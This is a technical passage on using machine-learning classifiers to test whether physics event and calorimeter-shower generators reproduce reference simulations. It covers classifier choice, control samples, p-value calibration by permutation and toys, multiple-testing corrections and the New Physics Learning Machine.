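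For the charged-pion showers of another generator, DNNCaloSim, the result was reversed, with an AUC of 0.676 on voxel energies and 0.819 on high-level features. The high-level features are functions of the voxel energies and the incident energy. The low-level classifier received both, so an ideal version could compute the features and do at least as well as the high-level classifier, but the real one scored 0.14 lower. The high-level AUC was the larger of the two for six of the twelve pion submissions, so a test on voxels alone would have made half the generators look better than they should.

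The form of the features matters for the same reason. An invertible transformation, such as taking a logarithm, multiplies both densities by the same factor and leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, so an ideal classifier would give the same result either way, but a real one does not. Voxel energies span several orders of magnitude, and Krause and colleagues note that a classifier trained on the raw energies can rely mainly on the brightest voxels. Taking logarithms makes it more sensitive to errors in the faint voxels, but those errors may not affect a physics analysis. Das and colleagues preferred unnormalised energies because their classifier then overfitted less and gave better-calibrated probabilities.

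The analyst can also add high-level features to the low-level ones. Das and colleagues did this for collisions that produce one to three jets and a Z boson that decays to two muons. They expected their generator to blur the peak in the muon pair's mass and the distribution of angular distances between jets, so they gave the classifier both quantities directly. They also inverted the angular distances to help the classifier focus on jets that lie close together.

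### Choosing the classifier

Boosted decision trees suit a short list of high-level features. The features need no scaling, because each cut depends only on the order of the values. Krause and colleagues note that trees have historically outperformed neural networks on this kind of data. But each cut uses only one feature, so describing a pattern spread over hundreds of voxels takes many cuts.

A dense network connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so it combines many features at once. The one in the CaloChallenge had two hidden layers of 2,048 units each, and it had to learn from the data which voxels are neighbours. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in the calorimeter, so the geometry is part of its design. Krause and colleagues trained both kinds on the electron showers. The convolutional network was much more sensitive and raised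 many generators' AUCs to nearly 1. Both networks were tested on the same showers, so the dense network had missed real differences.

A classifier that takes a list of particles must give the same output whatever their order. In a Deep Sets network, one small network processes each particle separately, the results are summed or averaged, and a second network turns the total into a score. An average does not directly record the number of particles, so the analyst should supply that number as an extra feature if the network averages. Graph networks such as ParticleNet, a standard jet classifier, also compare each particle with its nearest neighbours, while transformers compare it with every other particle. Chahine, D'Alfonso and colleagues (2026), in *De⁺e⁻FFUSION*, used a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to test simulated detector hits from a proposed electron–positron collider.

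The table shows what shares of the available events several tests used to train the classifier, choose its final state, and compute the score.

| Test | Data | Classifier | Shares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | Photon showers | Dense | 66 / 17 / 17 |
| Das and colleagues | Z boson and one jet | Dense | 45 / 5 / 50 |
| *OmniJet-α* | Jets | Deep Sets | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| Sadek and colleagues | Heavy-ion collisions | Dense; Deep Sets | 70 / 15 / 15 |
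| Chahine and colleagues | Detector hits | Transformer | 80 / 10 / 10 |

Kansal and colleagues object that no standard architecture can be sensitive to every discrepancy in every dataset. They add that training a new classifier for each generator means using a different test statistic each time, which makes the generators difficult to compare. Fixing the architecture and training procedure in advance removes some of this variation. If the AUCs from two architectures differ by more than the statistical noise, and the analyst has ruled out differences of format, the higher AUC is more informative. On average, no classifier can exceed the ideal AUC on held-out events, so a lower result usually means that the classifier missed something.

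### Undertrained and overtrained classifiers

An undertrained classifier gives an AUC near 0.5 and makes a bad generator look good. Chahine and colleagues demonstrated this with 50 untrained networks with random parameters. Their average AUC was 0.519, compared with 0.553 for trained networks on the same task.

A small network carries a similar risk. Sadek and colleagues describe their classifiers as lightweight and obtained AUCs of about 0.5 for simulated oxygen–oxygen collisions with up to about a thousand particles. The particle network in *OmniJet-α*'s test had hidden layers of only ten units. These results may reflect good generators, but the AUC alone cannot rule out a weak classifier.

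Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend a closure test, in which the analyst applies the classifier weights to the generated events and compares the resulting histograms with the reference. The histograms should agree if the classifier has learned the likelihood ratio. Disagreement shows that the classifier is unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is reliable, because one-dimensional histograms can miss wrong correlations.

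An overtrained classifier memorises random features of its training events. Das and colleagues deliberately overtrained one for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, on two Geant4 samples of the same pion showers. The AUC on test events stayed at 0.5, as it should for identical distributions, but the classifier weights spread further and further from 1. The AUC therefore did not reveal the overtraining, which would have made the log likelihood ratio less accurate. The training and validation losses did reveal it, as did a calibration curve, which compares the predicted probabilities with the observed fraction of reference events.

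### Sample size, class balance and event weights

The number of scoring events determines how much the AUC fluctuates, and the number of training events determines how much of a defect the classifier can find. Suppose each shower consists of 368 independent Gaussian features with a standard deviation of 1, and the generator shifts one of them by 0.1. The ideal AUC is 0.528. A simple linear classifier might score events along the difference between the two samples' averages. It has to estimate that difference for all 368 features, and the noise in the estimates for the 367 unshifted features partly hides the real shift.

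| Training events per sample | Expected AUC |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.509 |
| 80,000 | 0.520 |
| 800,000 | 0.527 |
| Unlimited | 0.528 |

The generator is equally bad in every row, so AUCs from tests with different training sizes are not comparable. A good score from a small sample may only mean that the classifier had too little data. Das and colleagues had 2.7 million training events for a Z boson with one jet but only 210,000 for a Z boson with three jets, where the classifier has to learn more features.

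If the two samples differ in size, the analyst can weight the events of the smaller one more heavily in the training loss, as Chahine and colleagues allow in their setup.

Event generators sometimes attach their own weights to events. In more precise calculations, some of these weights are negative because those events cancel an excess that others create. The analyst should multiply each event's term in the cross-entropy by its weight. The best classifier is then the same function as before, with the weighted density in place of *p*<sub>ref</sub>, provided this density is positive everywhere. Ignoring the signs adds events that should be subtracted, and the test may then reject a perfect generator.

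Negative weights also make training less stable. A reference event with weight −1 contributes +log *C* to the loss, and this term falls without limit as *C* approaches 0. A flexible network can therefore keep reducing its training loss by memorising such events, so the analyst should monitor the loss on held-out events. Negative weights also reduce the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², a common measure of a sample's statistical value. If 20% of 100,000 events have weight −1 and the rest have weight +1, the effective size is 36,000. The analyst computes the AUC from sums of weights instead of event counts, and the usual formula for its standard deviation no longer applies.

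### Conditional generators

A shower generator has to produce the right showers at each incident energy. If *c* stands for the incident energy and any other inputs, the likelihood ratio for a shower and its inputs together is

*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*, *c*)/*p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*, *c*) = [*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*|*c*)/*p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*|*c*)] × [*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*c*)/*p*<sub>gen</sub>(*c*)].

Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that the test checks the conditional distribution only if *c* has the same distribution in both samples, which makes the last factor 1. Otherwise, the classifier can use *c* to separate the samples. Suppose both samples cover energies from 1 to 1,000 GeV, but the reference energies are uniform in the logarithm and the generated ones are uniform in energy. A classifier that uses only the incident energy then reaches an AUC of 0.86, even if the generator is perfect. Training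 a classifier on *c* alone reveals the mismatch, because its AUC should be 0.5.

The classifier also needs *c* as an input. Without the incident energy, it could not detect a generator that produces 100 GeV showers for 50 GeV requests and vice versa, because a sample with equal numbers of both requests would still have the correct overall distribution of showers. Krause and colleagues checked the distribution of incident energies in every submission and gave the classifier the logarithm of the energy.

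Pooling all energies can still dilute the effect of a fault that occurs at only one of them. In the CaloChallenge's ATLAS datasets, the incident energy takes only 15 values, so an analyst could also compute a separate AUC for each energy.

Some generators take more than the physics inputs from the reference. For each event, Chahine and colleagues' model copies the number of particles and the mixture of processes that produced them from a randomly chosen training event. Both quantities are therefore correct by construction, so a good AUC isn't evidence that the model could have generated them itself.

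### Two controls

As a first control, the analyst gives different labels to two independent reference samples and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of checkpoint. The AUC should be 0.5 within its statistical uncertainty. For photon showers, Krause and colleagues obtained 0.499 on both low-level and high-level features.

For charged pions, the same control gave 0.609 on low-level features and 0.558 on high-level ones. The two Geant4 files came from slightly different versions of the ATLAS software, and the organisers had judged the differences too small to matter for physics. A generator that reproduced its training file perfectly would therefore have scored about 0.61 on low-level features. Without the control, readers would have blamed the generators for differences that already existed between the Geant4 files.

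Chahine and colleagues randomly divided their reference sample into halves five times and trained a classifier on each division. The average AUC was 0.522, with a standard deviation of 0.024 between runs. Their generator's AUC of 0.553 ± 0.016 looks much less conclusive when compared with 0.522 than with 0.5. The baseline may be somewhat too high, though. Their plot shows the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, which cannot fall below 0.5, and the ranges they quote for both controls also lie entirely above 0.5. Halving a sample leaves fewer events per class, which makes the control noisier than the test itself unless the analyst simulates more reference events.

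The second control compares the reference with a deliberately distorted copy, which the classifier should detect. It helps to choose a distortion whose ideal AUC is easy to calculate. Suppose the total energy of showers at a fixed incident energy follows a Gaussian with a relative width of 10%. Raising every voxel energy by 1% shifts the total by a tenth of its standard deviation, so a classifier that used only the total energy would reach an AUC of 0.528. With 20,000 scoring events per sample, that AUC is almost ten standard deviations above the chance value of 0.5. If a classifier trained on all the voxels scores clearly below 0.528, it has missed a defect that a histogram of the total energy would show.

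To test sensitivity to correlations, the analyst can exchange the energies of one calorimeter layer between showers of the same incident energy. This preserves every voxel's histogram but removes the connection between that layer and the others. The distorted copy should come from different reference events than the undistorted sample. Otherwise each event has a near-copy with the opposite label, and a network that memorises its training events will tend to misclassify their near-copies among the scoring events, pushing the AUC below 0.5.

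A control can fail even when the classifier is good. Das and colleagues obtained AUCs close to 0.5 for jets whose mass distribution they had cut off or slightly shifted, although both changes were visible in the classifier weights. In such cases, the analyst may need a different statistic rather than a larger network.

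## Turning the classifier's score into a valid p-value

Suppose a classifier reaches an AUC of 0.508 on held-out events. Whether this is evidence against the generator depends on how much the AUC would vary around 0.5 if the generator were perfect. Calibrating the test means finding this null distribution. For held-out events, a textbook formula often gives it. Otherwise, the analyst has to create datasets under the null hypothesis, by shuffling labels or drawing toy samples from the reference source, and repeat the test on each one.

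### Formulas for held-out events

If the generator is perfect, the held-out scores of both samples are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever the classifier has learned. The number of correctly classified events then follows a binomial distribution, and the accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*) for *n* held-out events in total.

That law is too cautious when the analyst fixes the number of events from each source and the classifier favours one label. Hediger and colleagues therefore treat the error rates of the two samples separately. Under the null hypothesis the two rates add up to 1, because the classifier labels the same share of both samples "reference". If *L*<sub>ref</sub> and *L*<sub>gen</sub> are the error rates on *N* reference and *M* generated events, their average has a standard deviation of

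½ √[*L*<sub>ref</sub>(1 − *L*<sub>ref</sub>)/*N* + *L*<sub>gen</sub>(1 − *L*<sub>gen</sub>)/*M*].

If a classifier labels 90% of the events in each sample "reference", its error rate is 0.1 on reference events and 0.9 on generated events. With 10,000 events per sample, the standard deviation of its accuracy is 0.0021, compared with 0.0035 under the binomial distribution.

The standard deviation of the AUC, given earlier, comes from the ranks of the reference events. Under the null hypothesis, these ranks are distributed like *N* numbers drawn without replacement from 1 to *N* + *M*, and the variance of their sum is *NM*(*N* + *M* + 1)/12. Dividing the standard deviation of the sum by *NM* gives the standard deviation of the AUC. For samples of equal size, it is close to 1/√(6*N*), which is 0.0018 for 50,000 held-out events per sample and 0.0058 for 5,000. An AUC of 0.508 is therefore 4.4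 standard deviations above chance with 50,000 events per sample and 1.4 with 5,000.

These formulas require only a set of events held out for scoring. The resulting p-values are invalid if the analyst also used those events to train the classifier or choose a checkpoint, or if the events depend on one another, as several showers from the same collision may.

The log likelihood ratio has no equally general formula. Chakravarti and colleagues propose a normal approximation based on the scores of held-out reference events. For a related statistic, an average of estimated density ratios, they found this approximation poor in practice and used resampling instead. A few events with extreme ratios can dominate such an average, so it approaches a normal distribution slowly.

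### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test gives a valid p-value for any statistic. If the generator is perfect, event labels are arbitrary, and the true labelling is no more likely than any shuffled one to give a large statistic. The analyst shuffles the labels *P* times and recomputes the statistic each time. If *k* of the shuffled values are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*P* + 1).

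The added 1 counts the true labelling as one of the possible labellings. Some definitions omit it, including the one in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017). Without it, 100 shuffles give a p-value of zero whenever the observed statistic is the largest, which happens for about 1 in 100 perfect generators. Hediger and colleagues include the 1, and in their example, where two five-dimensional Gaussian samples differ in one correlation, the p-value is 0.0099, or 1/101, the smallest that 100 shuffles can give.

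If the classifier scores held-out events, it stays fixed, and the analyst only reassigns labels to the existing scores after each shuffle. If it scores its own training events, the analyst has to retrain it after every shuffle, because a classifier always fits some of the random features of its training sample. Grosso and colleagues show that their likelihood-ratio statistic is positive on training events even when both samples come from the reference. On held-out events it is typically negative, because the random features that the classifier learned do not recur there. The statistic's expected value under the null hypothesis is therefore not zero in either case.

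Retraining the classifier for each shuffle of the labels makes the p-value valid, but a poorly chosen statistic can still make the test useless. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that a very flexible classifier can label all its training events correctly for the true labels and for every shuffle. The observed accuracy is then no higher than the shuffled ones, so the test cannot detect a difference between the samples.

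Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, state that the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be correct for samples of any size if the events are exchangeable under the null hypothesis and the analyst did not use the labels to choose the classifier's settings. An analyst who did use the labels, for example to select a checkpoint on the scored events, has to repeat the selection after each shuffle.

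Events are exchangeable if swapping their labels leaves the joint distribution of the samples unchanged. This fails if only the reference events carry negative weights, since the weights then reveal the labels. It also fails if the generator takes its incident energies one by one from the reference events, which creates matched pairs. The analyst should then swap labels only within pairs. Shuffling across pairs adds variation that the unshuffled samples do not have, which usually makes the test reject too rarely.

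Permutation also treats the pooled events as fixed. *Learning New Physics from Data* (2024) uses it to compare two samples of collisions without simulating the expected background. The paper notes that permutation ignores fluctuations of the combined sample, but calls it the natural choice when the background is unknown.

### Toy samples from the reference source

In a generator test, the analyst can usually produce more reference events. They can then draw two independent reference samples, label one "generated", and run the whole procedure, including the training. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution directly. Grosso and colleagues did this for held-out accuracy with 100 pairs of 2,000-event samples from a standard Gaussian, training on half of the events and scoring the rest. The accuracies had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.011, as the formula predicts.

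Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, call calibration with toys the gold standard when it is feasible. Like permutation with retraining, it lets the analyst use every event for both training and scoring while still controlling the false-alarm rate. In a search for new particles, the toys are only as accurate as the background model. In a generator test they are exact, because the null hypothesis is that the generator reproduces the source from which the toys are drawn.

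The drawback is simulation time. A test with 100,000 showers per sample and 300 toys needs 60 million additional showers. At 100 seconds each, they would take about 190 years to simulate on one processor, not counting training.

In 2003, Friedman proposed a different procedure, in which one keeps the sample under test, draws many fresh samples from the reference source, and trains a classifier on each pairing. The resulting statistics would serve as the null distribution, so that the test would not depend on a single reference sample. Taken literally, this procedure does not give a null distribution, because the sample under test is in every pairing and any fault in the generator affects every statistic. The observed statistic comes from one more such pairing, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the others. The test therefore rejects with probability α, however bad the generator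 is.

In the earlier example, the generator's mean is off by 0.05. With 10,000 events per sample, Friedman's pairings give differences in means that scatter around roughly 0.05, so an observed difference of 0.05 has a p-value near 0.5. Today's practice, as Amram and colleagues describe it, is instead to draw both samples from the reference source. The differences then scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.0141, so the observed 0.05 is 3.5 standard deviations from 0.

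One can also keep the reference sample fixed and replace only the generated sample with fresh reference events. This is valid because, under the null hypothesis, the generated sample comes from the same distribution as those events.

### The price of high significance

With *P* shuffles or toys, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(*P* + 1). The table shows the minimum *P* needed to reach several significances, with illustrative computing times that assume one millisecond per shuffle of held-out scores and ten minutes per retraining.

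| Significance *Z* | p-value | Minimum *P* | Shuffling only | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 43 | 0.04 seconds | 7 hours |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 740 | 0.7 seconds | 5 days |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 31,600 | 32 seconds | 7 months |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 3.5 million | 1 hour | 66 years |

With the minimum number of shuffles, the analyst reaches the stated significance only if no shuffled value exceeds the observed one. Measuring a p-value with a relative error of about 10% takes around 100 shuffled values above the observed one, and so 100 times as many shuffles. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons estimate that five standard deviations requires about ten million toys, which is too many for most current models.

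A common shortcut is to run a few hundred toys and fit a curve to the results. *Guiding New Physics Searches with Unsupervised Learning* (2018) estimates the mean and variance of its statistic from permutations and relies on a normal distribution for large samples. Users of the New Physics Learning Machine often compare their toys with a chi-squared distribution. Amram and colleagues stress that the evidence for the chi-squared distribution is empirical, and that in practice analysts take p-values from the toys and use the fit mainly as a diagnostic.

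Even if the curve has the right shape, its parameters are uncertain. With 300 toys and a Gaussian curve, a fitted significance of 5 has an uncertainty of about 0.2, which changes the p-value by a factor of two to three in either direction. A wrong shape can cause a larger error. Suppose the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and the analyst fits a Gaussian with the same mean and width. A result five standard deviations above the mean then has a true p-value of 0.00035, or *Z* = 3.4. A histogram of 300 toys would show this much asymmetry, but a milder asymmetry could go unnoticed and still distort the far tail. Without a theoretical reason for the curve, it is safer to report only that *Z* exceeds 2.7, the limit for 300 toys.

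### Why the spread over trainings is not the null distribution

Many analysts train the classifier several times from different random starting points and quote the mean and standard deviation of the AUCs, for example 0.508 ± 0.001. This looks like an excess of eight standard deviations over 0.5. But if all the networks scored the same 5,000 events per sample, the true excess is about 1.4 standard deviations, as calculated above. The small spread shows only that the networks rank the events alike. If the held-out reference events happen to score high, they score high with every network, so retraining cannot reveal the fluctuation.

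The error can also go the other way. Suppose unstable training makes the AUCs of individual networks scatter by 0.01, and each sample has 50,000 held-out events. Each network is a fixed function with its own valid test, and a network chosen in advance with an AUC of 0.510 is 5.5 standard deviations above 0.5. But an average reported as 0.510 ± 0.010 looks compatible with chance.

The spread over trainings still helps judge whether training is reproducible. To get a p-value for the average AUC, the analyst can shuffle the held-out labels, recompute every network's AUC with the same shuffled labels, and average these AUCs, all without retraining. The null standard deviation of the average is never larger than that of a single AUC, so the simple formula gives a conservative p-value.

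Chahine and colleagues divided a reference sample into two halves five times, which captures some sampling variation. This resembles a permutation test with five shuffles, which cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

### When reference events are scarce

The CaloChallenge's test used all 121,000 photon showers in the evaluation file. A toy of the same size needs twice that number, so the file is too small for even one. Smaller toys have a wider null distribution than the full-sized test. Permutation avoids the problem because it needs no new events.

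Another option is the bootstrap. Chakravarti and colleagues pool the held-out events of both samples, draw from the pool with replacement, assign labels at random and recompute the statistic. This approximates the null distribution, whereas permutation is exact. Resampling each sample separately instead estimates the uncertainty of the observed AUC, and the resampled values centre on the observed AUC rather than on 0.5.

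Resampling events before splitting them into training and scoring sets can bias the test. If an analyst resamples each sample to its original size and then uses half for training, about 39% of the scoring events have an exact copy in the training half, with the same label. A network that memorises its training events will classify these copies correctly, producing an AUC above 0.5 even for a perfect generator. To avoid this, Chakravarti and colleagues keep the training and test sets from overlapping when they bootstrap the uncertainty of an estimated signal fraction.

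Cross-validation makes better use of a small sample by splitting it into *k* parts, or folds, and scoring each with a classifier trained on the rest. But the scores are not independent, because events scored in one fold help train the classifiers for the others, so the formulas for a single held-out sample do not strictly apply to the pooled scores. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons describe the resulting p-values as slightly biased, and Amram and colleagues recommend calibrating them with toys. Random forests have a similar problem. About a third of the trees are trained without a given event and can score it, but these "out-of-bag" scores depend on one another in a complicated way, so Hediger and colleagues shuffle the labels and retrain.

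Retraining for five folds and 740 shuffles requires 3,700 trainings. It takes less computation to calculate a p-value for each fold, which is valid by itself, and multiply the smallest by the number of folds, *k*. This Bonferroni correction is valid for any dependence between the folds, but it reduces the test's power.

### Several generators, classifiers or checkpoints

If an analyst runs independent tests on 20 perfect generators, each at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Under the Bonferroni correction, the analyst rejects a generator only if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The correction remains valid when the tests share one reference sample, which correlates their results.

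The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *k*α/*m*, and rejects the generators with the *k* smallest p-values. On average, at most a fraction α of the rejections are mistakes. This holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence, and a stricter version covers other kinds of dependence. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons consider the procedure suitable for screening, which identifies cases that deserve a closer look.

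An analyst who tries several classifiers on one generator can use the largest of their significances as the test statistic, which can give more power than a Bonferroni correction. After each shuffle, the analyst recomputes all the significances and again keeps the largest, so the resulting p-value accounts for the correlation between the classifiers. The kernel test MMDAgg calibrates several kernel widths together in a similar way.

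None of these corrections helps when the analyst selects the generator that looks best. Suppose ten checkpoints of a generator all have a true AUC of 0.510, and each test uses 10,000 held-out events per sample. A typical checkpoint then scores 2.4 standard deviations above chance. If the ten measured AUCs fluctuate independently, the lowest is 0.504 on average, less than one standard deviation above chance, so the chosen checkpoint appears to pass. The final test therefore needs events from both sources that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

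### Simulated false-alarm rates

Amram and colleagues advise checking the false-alarm rate even when theory guarantees it, because a programming error can break the guarantee. The check involves running the complete test on many pairs of samples from the same source, which should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab measured the false-alarm rate for held-out accuracy with the normal approximation, using Gaussian samples of 25 to 10,000 events. The rate stayed at or below the intended 5%, within random variation of about two percentage points for 100 repetitions per sample size. In trials with research papers and photographs of faces, their neural-network test gave false alarms 0.2% of the time, using around 200 held-out examples.

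Rosenblatt and colleagues tested cross-validated accuracy in 1,000 repetitions, each with 300 shuffles and new folds after every shuffle. Their samples had 40 examples and 23 features, and the rejection rates were all below 5%. Accuracy can take only about 40 different values with 40 examples, so many shuffles tie with the observed result and the test rejects less often than the 5% level allows. With 20,000 held-out events, the steps between possible accuracies are far smaller than the standard deviation, and this effect disappears.

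These studies support the methods in small problems, but they do not show that a particular pipeline for showers with thousands of voxels is free of errors, such as a leak between its training and scoring events. A single comparison between two reference samples would expose a large leak. However, it gives only one draw from the null distribution, so it would not reveal a false-alarm rate of 8% instead of 5%.

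### Testing while events accumulate

All the methods so far require a sample size fixed in advance. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) describes the temptation to collect more data after an inconclusive test and then test again. If an analyst tests at 5%, doubles the number of held-out events and tests again at 5% on all of them, the total false-alarm rate is about 8%, and further attempts raise it.

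Sequential tests allow the analyst to stop at any time. Many of them use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1, so a large value is evidence against the generator. A classifier can produce one by betting on labels:

1. Toss a coin to decide whether the next event comes from the reference or the generator.
2. Let a classifier trained on the earlier events predict the label.
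3. If it gave probability *q* to the correct label, multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by 2*q*.
4. Add the event to the training sample and continue.

If the generator is perfect, the coin makes both labels equally likely for any event, so the factor averages exactly 1. The probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the analyst can reject the generator as soon as the total reaches 20. *Advanced Tutorial* (2025) presents a sequential test of this kind, which Lhéritier and Cazals introduced in 2018. The test works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

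The logarithm of the total after *n* events is *n* times the difference between log 2 and the average cross-entropy. For the generator with the shifted mean, the best classifier adds about 0.00031 per event to this logarithm. After 20,000 events the total is typically around 500, equivalent to a p-value of 0.002. The AUC test with a fixed sample size gave a p-value of about 0.0002, so being able to stop early makes the evidence roughly ten times weaker here. A real classifier would do worse, because it has to learn during the test and overconfident predictions shrink the total. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* adds regularisation to the betting strategy and reports more power than earlier strategies on real and synthetic problems.

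E-values are still rarely used in fundamental physics. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons see little reason to replace p-values when the dataset is fixed and an analyst can calibrate the test with toys. The sequential version is more useful for monitoring a generator in production, where the analyst wants to check each batch of new events as it arrives.

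## The likelihood-ratio version: the New Physics Learning Machine

The log likelihood ratio is good at detecting defects in rare regions of the data, but computing it only on held-out events leaves fewer events in which to find them. The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) computes the ratio on the same events used to train the classifier and uses toy samples to account for overfitting. D'Agnolo and Wulzer devised it to search collider data for signals that no theory had specified in advance, and physicists now also use it to test generators.

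### The tested density as a distorted reference

NPLM describes the density of the tested events as the reference density multiplied by a correction:

*p*<sub>test</sub>(*x*) = *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) e<sup>*f*(*x*)</sup>.

When the tested events come from a generator, *f* is log(*p*<sub>gen</sub>/*p*<sub>ref</sub>). It is positive where the generator produces too many events, negative where it produces too few, and zero where the two densities are equal. The classifier weight is *p*<sub>ref</sub>/*p*<sub>gen</sub>, so *f* is minus the logarithm of that weight.

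The analyst chooses a family of possible functions *f*, and training finds a member that fits the data well. Grosso and colleagues show how much the family matters by testing 50 points drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians against a standard Gaussian reference. When the family contained only single Gaussians, the best fit looked much like the reference, and the p-value was 0.68. With two Gaussians, it fell to 0.05. With 15, the test failed again because the model could fit random clusters in any sample of 50 points, so samples from the reference gave likelihood ratios just as large. The family therefore has to be flexible, but regularisation has to keep it from fitting every fluctuation.

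### Deriving the statistic from the Poisson likelihood

In a collider search the number of recorded events is itself random, so NPLM starts from the extended likelihood, which includes the Poisson probability of that number. If a hypothesis predicts ν events on average, with density *p*, the likelihood of observing *M* events is

*L* = (e<sup>−ν</sup> ν<sup>*M*</sup>/*M*!) ∏ *p*(*x*).

The null hypothesis predicts ν<sub>0</sub> events with density *p*<sub>ref</sub>, and the alternative predicts ν<sub>*f*</sub> events with density *p*<sub>*f*</sub>. For the moment, let *f* include any difference in the expected numbers, so that e<sup>*f*</sup> = ν<sub>*f*</sub> *p*<sub>*f*</sub>/(ν<sub>0</sub> *p*<sub>ref</sub>). The factorials cancel in the ratio of the two likelihoods, and twice its logarithm is

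*t* = 2 log(*L*<sub>*f*</sub>/*L*<sub>0</sub>) = 2 [ν<sub>0</sub> − ν<sub>*f*</sub> + Σ<sub>tested</sub> *f*(*x*)].

The analyst doesn't know ν<sub>*f*</sub>, but it equals ν<sub>0</sub> times the average of e<sup>*f*</sup> over the reference distribution, which the *N* reference events can estimate. In a generator test, the analyst decides how many events to generate, so their number carries no information and ν<sub>0</sub> is simply *M*. The statistic becomes

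*t* = 2 [Σ<sub>tested</sub> *f*(*x*) − (*M*/*N*) Σ<sub>ref</sub> (e<sup>*f*(*x*)</sup> − 1)].

The alternative is in the numerator, so a large *t* is evidence against the generator. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) derive the same formula in an appendix to *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, but the density ratio is inverted in one intermediate line. That line would make *t* decrease as the alternative fits better. The next line and the final result have the correct sign.

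The sum over reference events stops the classifier from inflating *t* by raising *f* everywhere. Starting from *f* = 0, adding a constant *c* changes the first sum by *Mc* and the subtracted term by *M*(e<sup>*c*</sup> − 1). The second change is larger for any nonzero *c*, so *t* falls. For the exact *f*, the subtracted term averages zero and *t* averages 2*M* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the generated density from the reference density. The evidence against a faulty generator therefore grows in proportion to the number of tested events.

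### Learning *f*

The classifier learns *f* by minimising a weighted logistic loss. Each tested event contributes log(1 + e<sup>−*f*(*x*)</sup>), and each reference event contributes (*M*/*N*) log(1 + e<sup>*f*(*x*)</sup>). This is the cross-entropy written in terms of *f*, with the weight *M*/*N* correcting for the different sample sizes. With enough data, the minimum is therefore again at the likelihood ratio, e<sup>*f*</sup> = *p*<sub>gen</sub>/*p*<sub>ref</sub>.

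The original neural-network version minimises −*t*/2 instead, so training maximises the statistic directly. But this loss has no lower limit, because a flexible network can raise *f* indefinitely at a tested event with no reference events nearby. Users of this version therefore clip the network's weights to a fixed range. The logistic loss cannot fall below zero, but with finite samples its minimum does not exactly maximise *t*. Grosso and colleagues found similar sensitivity with both versions.

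Analysts usually make the reference sample several times larger than the tested one, so that its fluctuations matter little. Grosso and colleagues used unequal samples in an accuracy test and concluded that raising the ratio beyond about five would gain little.

### Kernels instead of a neural network

Letizia, Losapio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning new physics efficiently with nonparametric methods*, replaced the neural network with a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels:

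*f*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> exp(−‖*x* − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>‖²/2σ²).

Each kernel is a bump of width σ around a centre *c*<sub>*i*</sub>. A positive weight raises the estimated density ratio near the centre, and a negative weight lowers it. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the logistic loss plus a penalty, λ Σ<sub>*ij*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*</sub> *k*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *c*<sub>*j*</sub>), where *k* is the Gaussian kernel. The penalty discourages large weights and rapid changes in *f*.

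In principle, every event is a centre, but computing time then grows as the cube of the number of events and memory use as the square. Falkon, the software that Letizia and colleagues use, instead picks a random subset of events as centres, called Nyström centres. With 100,000 reference events and 10,000 tested events, using 10,000 centres cuts the number of pairs to compare from 12.1 billion to 1.1 billion.

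For simulated two-muon collisions described by five features, one training took 45 seconds with kernels and 4.2 hours with a neural network. For another dataset with 21 features, it took 23 seconds with kernels and 112 hours with a network. Part of the gap comes from hardware, since the kernels ran on GPUs and the networks on CPUs. Speed matters because every toy needs its own training. Run one after another, 300 toys for the two-muon data would take less than four hours with kernels and 53 days with the network.

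### Choosing the three settings

NPLM's users choose the kernel width, the number of centres and λ from reference events alone, so they do not have to repeat the tuning for every toy and they avoid favouring a defect they have already noticed.

- **Kernel width, σ.** Letizia and colleagues compute the distances between pairs of reference events and take roughly the 90th percentile. If the distances form several peaks, as they do when the data lie in separate clusters, Grossi and colleagues take a value on the far side of the first peak.
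- **Number of centres.** This should be at least about the square root of the total number of events. As it increases, the average *t* for pairs of reference samples rises and then levels off, and the analyst picks a value on the plateau.
- **Regularisation strength, λ.** The analyst makes it as small as possible while training remains stable and reasonably fast. For a 20-dimensional mixture with 50,000 events per sample, Grossi and colleagues found that computing time climbed steeply once λ fell to 10<sup>−9</sup>, and chose 10<sup>−7</sup>.

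These rules control the false-alarm rate, but the test is still more sensitive to some discrepancies than to others. Amram and colleagues note that narrow kernels are better at detecting narrow peaks, and wide kernels at detecting broad distortions. *Multiple testing for signal-agnostic searches of new physics with machine learning* (2024) explores one remedy, which is to combine tests with different settings.

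### Why scoring the training events is legitimate

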